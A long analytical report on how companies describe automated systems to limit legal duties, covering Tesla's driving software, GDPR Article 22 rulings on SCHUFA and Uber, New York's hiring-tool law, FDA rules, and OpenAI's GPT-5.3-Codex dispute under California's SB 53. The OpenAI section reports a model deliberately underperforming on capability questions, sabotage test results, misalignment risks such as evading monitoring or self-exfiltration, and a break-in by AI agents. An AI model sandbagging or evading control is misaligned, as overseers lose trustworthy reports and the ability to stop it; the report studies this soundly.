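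### The three-part test

Tesla's Level 2 label was mostly not an understatement, because it did not describe the system as less capable than it was. FSD still makes mistakes that a person has to catch, and in 2020 its limits were severe. Tesla's narrower statement that it had tested nothing in autonomous mode in California that year is the most open to challenge. If Smith is right about the law, the City Streets pilot was a test of an automated system, and Tesla should have reported it.

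The evidence suggests that Tesla did not deliberately understate its system's capability. Boeing's technical pilots knew that their software did more than the FAA's training group believed, but Moore and his colleagues at Tesla seem to have believed their description of the system as Level 2. They told the DMV that their chief executive's prediction was unrealistic. Tesla did know that it gave customers an inaccurate impression, and it continued to profit from that impression for years.

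Tesla's gains from the Level 2 label are the clearest part of the case. It kept its disengagement records private, ran a commercial ride service without filing the reports required of Waymo, and left its customers legally responsible as drivers. It could do this while describing its system roughly accurately, because the rules start at Level 3 and the manufacturer decides when its product reaches that level. Tesla records every time a driver switches the system off, so it will be the first to know when the Level 2 label is no longer accurate, while California has no routine way to find out.

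## Credit, hiring and medical software that only recommends

Tesla's duties in California depend on whether its software or its customer counts as the driver. Laws on automated decisions similarly distinguish between a machine and a person refusing a loan, rejecting an applicant or dismissing a worker. A company whose software scores people can usually point to an employee who made the final decision. That employee may have studied the case, or may have clicked "confirm" on a long list of cases. Clicking through a list is nominal human control, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome.

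### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

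The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a general prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

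Nearly all of this depends on the word "solely". If a bank's software turns down an applicant by itself, the bank has to explain the software's logic and offer an appeal to a human. If an employee reads the same output and presses the refusal button, and the law accepts that as a human decision, the bank owes neither under this article. The rest of data protection law still applies, but involving one employee removes the most burdensome duties.

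In guidance finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, summarises the standard as requiring more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

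In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. Its draft would replace the prohibition with a list of permitted cases, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. That would make automation easier to justify, but the draft keeps the word "solely", so companies would still gain by showing that a person decided. Cripps' *Uber’s €825 million fine*, on a penalty issued in August 2026, still bases its legal advice on the existing duties. Britain, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced the article under a 2025 act. The new text treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' guidance into law.

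### SCHUFA and the lender's decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly described its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

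If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 put no duties on it. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly, to include any act with a significant effect on a person, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the significance of the effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

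The judgment contains no other evidence on the human's role, such as how loan officers worked, how long they spent on an application or how often they lent to someone with a poor score. On the court's reasoning, their diligence would have made no difference, because the score had in practice already settled the matter. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court on the case, had been blunter, saying that a lender's decision in these circumstances has a "purely formal character" (quoted in Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

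Agreement between a loan officer and a credit score doesn't prove that the officer deferred to the score. A careful officer who ignored it might still refuse nearly all the same people, since someone with unpaid debts looks risky by any method. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which the officer followed the score even though the rest of the file pointed the other way.

The court's second argument doesn't depend on how loan officers behave. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender would owe her one but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court saw this as a risk of "circumventing" Article 22. Each company could truthfully refer the applicant to the other, and she would never learn why the lender refused her.

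A court in The Hague had avoided the same question in 2020, when it struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people to be investigated for possible welfare fraud. Biber reports that the judges thought a risk report significantly affected the person it named but did not rule on whether it was an automated decision, because they could decide the case on privacy grounds.

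SCHUFA accurately described itself as only sending scores, with lenders signing the refusals, but it understated its role by omitting how much the scores counted. Nothing in the judgment suggests that SCHUFA thought its legal position was false, and it argued the point openly, as Uber had done over its test cars in California. The position did benefit SCHUFA, which could keep its formula secret as long as the lender counted as the decision-maker.

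The ruling did not ban credit scoring, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorises it with adequate safeguards. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how scores are used, not how they are calculated. The ruling also leaves scoring firms a new defence. The CJEU did not quantify "strongly", so a firm can say that its customers treat the score as one factor among several, and usually only the customers know whether that is true.

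### Uber's drivers and the risk team in Kraków

SCHUFA said that another company made the decision. Uber, in a dispute with its drivers, said that its own staff did.

Uber told four drivers that it was permanently deactivating their accounts for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's account of the process. Software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, such as a driver cancelling many rides in a short time, possibly to collect cancellation fees. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then reviewed the case, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. As Uber described it, this is a better safeguard than many companies have.

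In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account because the drivers had not contested it, and under Dutch civil procedure an uncontested statement counts as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and denied the drivers information about the algorithm, without testing whether the reviews took place as Uber said.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did test this, and on 4 April 2023 it ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had said in its own privacy statement that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users it had identified as fraudulent. The messages to these three drivers named no specific conduct, and nobody from Uber had spoken to them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a first block and based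 its decision on the conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, describes this as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, and its message described the behaviour it objected to. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved, and the driver lost. Uber used the same fraud checks for all four drivers, so the outcomes differed because of what it could show its staff had done.

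The court found only that Uber had failed to prove a real review, not that the reviewers did nothing. Two employees could have studied a driver's trip records carefully without calling the driver, and for cancellation fraud the records might be enough. An interview can also be a formality. Courts probably give interviews weight because they leave evidence and because the driver may know something that the records don't show. The court also mentioned that the team was based in Kraków, but this seems to matter much less.

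Uber now had to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how it had weighted them. Instead, it sent more information about the human review and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. In October 2023 the district court rejected that argument and put the penalties due at €584,000, rising by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* from ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing details of its business model.

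The appeal court also gave companies a reason to keep a human in the process by holding that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and the people affected have the same interest in understanding it. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. Under that approach, a company would gain less from adding a token reviewer because it would still owe the explanation.

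In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the automated deactivation of drivers in Europe. The case arose from a complaint that a French human rights association brought for more than 170 drivers. The fine covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

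Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and has stopped the practices that the regulator identified.

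CNIL's list doesn't include permanent deactivations for fraud, the kind at issue in the 2023 case, so both sides may be partly right about those. Uber may well have had someone look at each case before permanently deactivating the driver, and that person may have added little to the software's conclusion. But the harm to a driver begins with the first block, which stops all income from the app before the review takes place.

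By the test used for the other cases, Uber probably understated the autonomy of its fraud software in court. It described the software as a first filter for human judgement but could not show that this judgement took place. Its privacy statement described the same deactivations as automated, which suggests Uber may have known that its account in court was wrong. It had been similarly inconsistent about its test cars. But a cautious lawyer might have drafted the privacy statement to cover more than Uber actually did, so the contradiction doesn't settle what the company believed. The account Uber gave in court spared it from having to explain itself for two years, but no longer.

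### What makes a review real

The drivers' case depended on evidence that a review had happened. A company could satisfy a court on that point with little evidence that the review did any good.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The person overseeing a system must understand enough to recognise when something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They also need time, training and a clear assignment. Without these conditions, according to the paper, an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Elish's moral crumple zone describes the same problem, which this paper approaches from the perspective of whoever designs the job.

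People tend to defer to automated systems and stop looking for contrary information, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Biber cites a study in which Ben Green concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms call for. If that is right, a company can employ honest reviewers with full authority to overrule the software and still have only nominal human control.

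A low rate of reviewers overruling the software is ambiguous, because reviewers of an excellent system should rarely disagree with it. A better check would be to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Records of how long they spend on each case and what they look at besides the score would also help. Companies can produce all of this cheaply. Uber, whose defence depended on its reviewers, gave the court no comparable figures.

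### New York City's hiring law

Employers increasingly use software to rank job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, covering an employer only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions that people have reached. An employer that counts the software's score for half of the decision, and an interview and a CV for a quarter each, therefore needs an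 audit, but one that weights all three equally does not. The employer sets the weights, and nobody outside can see whether its recruiters follow them.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is that a ratio below 0.8 looks suspicious. The law doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to do anything about it, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, but few employers would want to publish such a number.

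*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An employer that accepts that it needs an audit could therefore still dispute the audit's scope by claiming that its recruiters make the real decisions.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the job pages of 391 employers for public signs of compliance. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

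These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law, though they may look like widespread violations. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may use it but let people make the decision, in which case the law doesn't apply. It may also be covered by the law but have misread the rules or be ignoring them on purpose. An applicant looking at the website can't tell which explanation is true. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit cannot count as evidence of a violation. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't.

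For the same reason, the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because hiring software is mostly fair by this measure. But an employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that its recruiters made the decisions and publish nothing.

A December 2025 audit by the office of the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They called the enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical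 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that relies on employers' disclosures will struggle to detect breaches when employers don't make them. The 17 instances suggest that some of the missing disclosures in the 2024 study did conceal breaches. But these are only potential breaches, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the city.

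In hiring, the employer has a reason to understate the tool's role, though it deploys the tool rather than develops it. Vendors can help by marketing a ranking tool as mere support for recruiters. What the employer knew is harder to establish than in any of the earlier cases. Boeing's employees put their reasons in minutes and messages that investigators later obtained, whereas an employer that thinks "our recruiters have the final say" need not write anything down.

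### Medical software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must work with medical information such as patient records and not analyse images or signals from medical instruments. It must make its recommendations to a health professional, not directly to patients. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

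A developer whose software meets these conditions can sell it without the FDA's review and without a device maker's duty to report malfunctions. It doesn't have to tell the agency that it believes its software qualifies. The doctor still owes the patient the ordinary duty of care and would normally be the first person the patient sues over a bad decision, although some medical developers have chosen to accept liability.

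Under Article 22, European courts look at what the human contributed, at least when a case reaches them. The American condition about independent review depends on whether the software was meant to make a check possible, so software does not become a device merely because a doctor never checks its recommendations. The SAE similarly relies on design intent for cars, and both approaches leave an opening for a developer whose stated intention is more modest than the way customers use its product.

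The test requires more than a line in the manual saying that doctors remain responsible. The FDA expects the developer to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed when tested. If a program warns of a dangerous drug combination and cites the guideline it relied on, a doctor can read the guideline and disagree. But a doctor cannot retrace the reasoning of a program that uses a large statistical model to combine two hundred entries in a patient's record into a recommendation to start treatment for sepsis, even if it shows which entries counted most. Calling this second program an aid to independent judgement would understate its role, even if the developer meant it honestly.

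The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a medical device if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options. One of the agency's concerns was automation bias, since a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it. In January 2026 it relaxed the guidance, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

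A sensible argument for the change is that the old rule gave developers a reason to add options no competent doctor would choose, which made the software worse without making doctors' review any more real. But a single recommendation is also the easiest output to approve without thinking, so meaningful review now depends more on whether doctors can and do check the basis for the recommendation. The change also lets developers decide for themselves in more cases that their products are exempt.

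The FDA's guidance is stricter about software that supports time-critical decisions. It does not exempt this software from regulation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certified autopilots on the assumption that a pilot would take over within seconds, which left the risk with the pilot.

The exclusion of image analysis is the hardest part of the test to evade, because it depends only on the kind of data the software reads. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a program that marks possible bleeding on a CT scan of the head for a radiologist to confirm. In American law that program is a device even if a senior radiologist studies every scan, so the developer can't lower the program's category by promising more supervision. The rule is crude and may catch some simple programs that a doctor could easily check. The EU's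 AI Act, by contrast, exempts some high-risk uses where the system does only preparatory work for a human's assessment, which again raises the question of how much that assessment adds.

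## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the autonomy threshold

The FDA decides which medical software counts as a device, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own rules. They publish policies stating what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, and they test their own models against those policies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of these companies to follow their policies. A dispute over the new law began a month later, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity ability higher than it could prove, but concluded that the model could not act alone for long enough to need further safeguards.

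### Thresholds that developers write themselves

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced policies of this kind in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published such policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

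Such a policy is a conditional promise in which the developer names a danger, describes the ability that would make it realistic, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has that ability. Its advantage is that developers don't have to apply heavy safeguards to weak models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

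OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it sets in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the results and recommends whether the model has crossed a threshold. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment", so a test score alone does not decide it. The company therefore classifies its own product, as carmakers do under the SAE standard, but based on measurements rather than design intent.

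### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), depends on three definitions:

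- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.
- A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

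The last of these conditions makes autonomy part of the legal definition. A billion-dollar cyberattack would not meet that condition if a person closely directed the model through it.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds and the risks of using models inside the company, but leaves the content to the developer. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

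SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and whether a company is following its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53 therefore makes a company's legal obligations depend on its own wording. A developer that no longer wants to provide a safeguard it promised at some level of capability can publicly amend the promise and explain why. It can also conclude that its model has not reached that level, so it could benefit from understating what the model can do.

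### A High rating as a precaution

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds OpenAI set on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. The clearest gain was on a set of 15 simulated scenarios, where it passed 80 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so the score reflects the model's best performance and is weak evidence of its reliability. OpenAI considered good results on all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

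Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes his post calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI added safeguards along with the rating, all aimed at people who might misuse the model. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked people who often used its riskier abilities to verify their identity.

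The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, was concerned about a different danger, that the model might act against its developer's wishes by sabotaging research, hiding its abilities, or copying itself out of the company's control. AI researchers call a model with such tendencies misaligned. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not putting them in place.

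OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that its policy's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

### What the policy required

Both sides were arguing about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the row for a High rating in cybersecurity. One column describes the risk, and the next lists the required safeguards.

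The risk column lists two dangers. The first is that attackers could automate and multiply their attacks. The second is that a model on OpenAI's own computers could get past the company's restrictions and monitoring, which might leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk. The description of the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but in the safeguards column OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy.

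OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. Safeguards against misalignment address only the second danger, which requires a model with both abilities. If a company required these safeguards for a model with only one of the abilities, it would be guarding against something that, by its own account, could not yet happen.

The main problem with this reading is that the safeguards column already contains conditions. OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use. If it had also meant to limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, that column was the obvious place to say so.

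The framework's reporting requirement also counts against OpenAI. When safeguards against misalignment are due, OpenAI has to write a report arguing that they are sufficient, and the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that the report could make. That claim would be unnecessary if a lack of autonomy meant that no report was due.

A separate passage on long-range autonomy can support either side. It calls for a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", which seems to support the Midas Project's reading. But the passage appears under the heading "Potential response", next to steps that OpenAI would plainly take only after finding long-range autonomy. Read the same way, the report is due once a model has both High capability and long-range autonomy.

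The Midas Project's reading of the policy is more natural, though OpenAI may well be right about what it intended. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

A company that sincerely misread its own published framework could still have violated SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework.

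The timing also weakens OpenAI's position. The company announced its intended meaning in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. It could have changed the framework before the release, and SB 53 would have required it only to publish the change and a justification.

### Whether the model could act alone

Even on OpenAI's reading, its Preparedness Framework required the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human".

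In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxies, such as a public benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

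Other parts of the same document make the model sound more independent. OpenAI described the results on its simulated scenarios as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model before release, found it still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had already promoted an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as "coherently working over millions of tokens in a single task", where a token is a word or part of one. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

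"Improved" is a comparison with earlier models, though, and a model can improve and still fall short of a threshold. Some of the results also supported OpenAI's position. Irregular, a security company that evaluated the model, found that it solved none of a set of longer scenarios that required planning over many stages. In other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and Irregular had to restart it. Such a model would probably struggle to run a long operation in secret.

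OpenAI's two ratings are still hard to reconcile. One way for a model to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate an entire operation against a reasonably well defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that could would come close to having long-range autonomy, since the framework's example of what a model with long-range autonomy could do is carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI could answer that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that its testers gave the model its goal, whereas a misaligned model would have to choose its own goal and get past the company's monitoring. That difference is real, but OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave it.

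OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust way to rule that out either. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required.

In sabotage tests by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo said that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", which is the type of argument OpenAI was making. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so the tests did not measure long-range autonomy. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, which makes a low score on any proxy a little less reassuring.

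### Precaution in one rating and not the other

Much of what OpenAI did with this release suggests that it was not understating the model's capabilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity, although it could not prove that the rating was warranted, and accepted the burden of the misuse safeguards. When a model refuses to answer questions in tests about dangerous knowledge, OpenAI also counts the refusals as successes in deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, which raises the model's score. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3 per cent of the questions. Under this method, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly and refused eight would score 68 per cent instead of 60.

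But OpenAI had the safeguards for those ratings ready. It had released earlier models with the biology safeguards and had spent months preparing the cybersecurity ones. It was not ready for misalignment. The company monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI therefore stopped being cautious at the one threshold for which it lacked the safeguard. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if cost had influenced the judgment.

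The case is incomplete under the test applied to Boeing and Tesla. It is unproven that OpenAI's description was too low, since there was no agreed way to measure long-range autonomy and so no good test for the model to fail. OpenAI's potential gain is clearer. The stricter reading would have required monitoring that could stop the model in time, or another convincing safeguard, before OpenAI used the model widely inside the company.

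There is little evidence that OpenAI thought its description was false. It disclosed that its policy was ambiguous, that it lacked a proper test and that its monitoring had limits, and the Midas Project built much of its case on those disclosures. Boeing's technical pilots, by contrast, kept quiet about what they knew. OpenAI's conduct was closer to that of Uber, which in 2016 argued openly for a reading of the rules that suited it.

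### No penalty so far, and a new framework

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, the office had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In November the California Attorney General's Office did sue OpenAI, over a break-in that July by AI agents running on experimental models. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, though the complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Under the law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally has to reach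 the scale of a catastrophe.

In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

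On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate policy for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework, which both sides had argued from in February, continues to describe the company's own practices, including some that go beyond the law. Departing from it now would probably not by itself breach the duty to follow a published framework, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still be a violation.

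OpenAI also promises less on this point in the new framework. The framework sorts cybersecurity ability into three tiers but doesn't list required safeguards for them, and OpenAI says it tailors its measures to each model and how that model is deployed. There are also tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory". A model reaches the second of these only if it can match an expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade detection, so autonomy alone would not be enough.

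A more generous explanation for the change is that a company facing penalties for breaking its promises has reason to keep its ambitious ones out of the binding document, and may publish more of them if they carry no legal risk. OpenAI's practice has also moved towards what the Midas Project wanted. OpenAI says that it now monitors all agentic uses of Astra for misalignment, including in training and evaluation, and that the monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted a stronger version of a law it had opposed.

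### Capable models below the compute threshold

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so none of these arguments matters for a model below that compute line. In its reply to the Midas Project, as Nolan reported it, OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below it.

Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a developer can plan how many operations a training run will take, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward the total, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by training a model to just under it and fine-tuning it later. The law does not mention the computing power spent on a second model whose answers served as training data, although developers often use large models to teach smaller ones.

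Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3 × 10^25 in the third. After two years, an equally capable model would fall outside the law.

The developer could describe such a model's abilities accurately, or advertise it as the best available, and the model would still fall below the threshold, so SB 53 would not require a risk report for it. Boeing, Tesla and Uber, by contrast, each had to describe their product in a particular way to stay out of a stricter category.

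Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the reports that SB 53 requires do not have to state how much computing power went into training a model. A company that has trained a single model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer. But it must report incidents only for frontier models, and the law merely encourages reporting for its other models.

A lower compute threshold would solve the problem only briefly if training methods kept improving. According to the act's opening findings, as AGORA reproduces them, models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and more legislation may then be needed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem because it applies to models based on what they might be able to do, but the framework OpenAI now uses to comply with SB 53 takes its scope from the legal definitions, including the compute threshold.

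California has a way to revise its computing-power threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can check. Developers can readily tell in advance whether they will meet a computing-power threshold, but this is hard for anyone else to check because only the developer knows the figure for certain.

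## AI agents and terms that make the user responsible

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about a developer's promises to the public, and people who use an AI agent also make promises to its developer when they accept the terms of use. An agent may take many steps without the user watching any of them. Developers promote agents on how much they can do unaided, but their terms generally make the user responsible for what the agent does.

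### Advertisements and terms

Anthropic tells consumers in its terms that its services may "take actions on your behalf", such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. It makes the user responsible for all of these "Actions". According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic also warns that Actions may not "operate as you intended". A user can therefore be responsible for something Claude did that the user never wanted.

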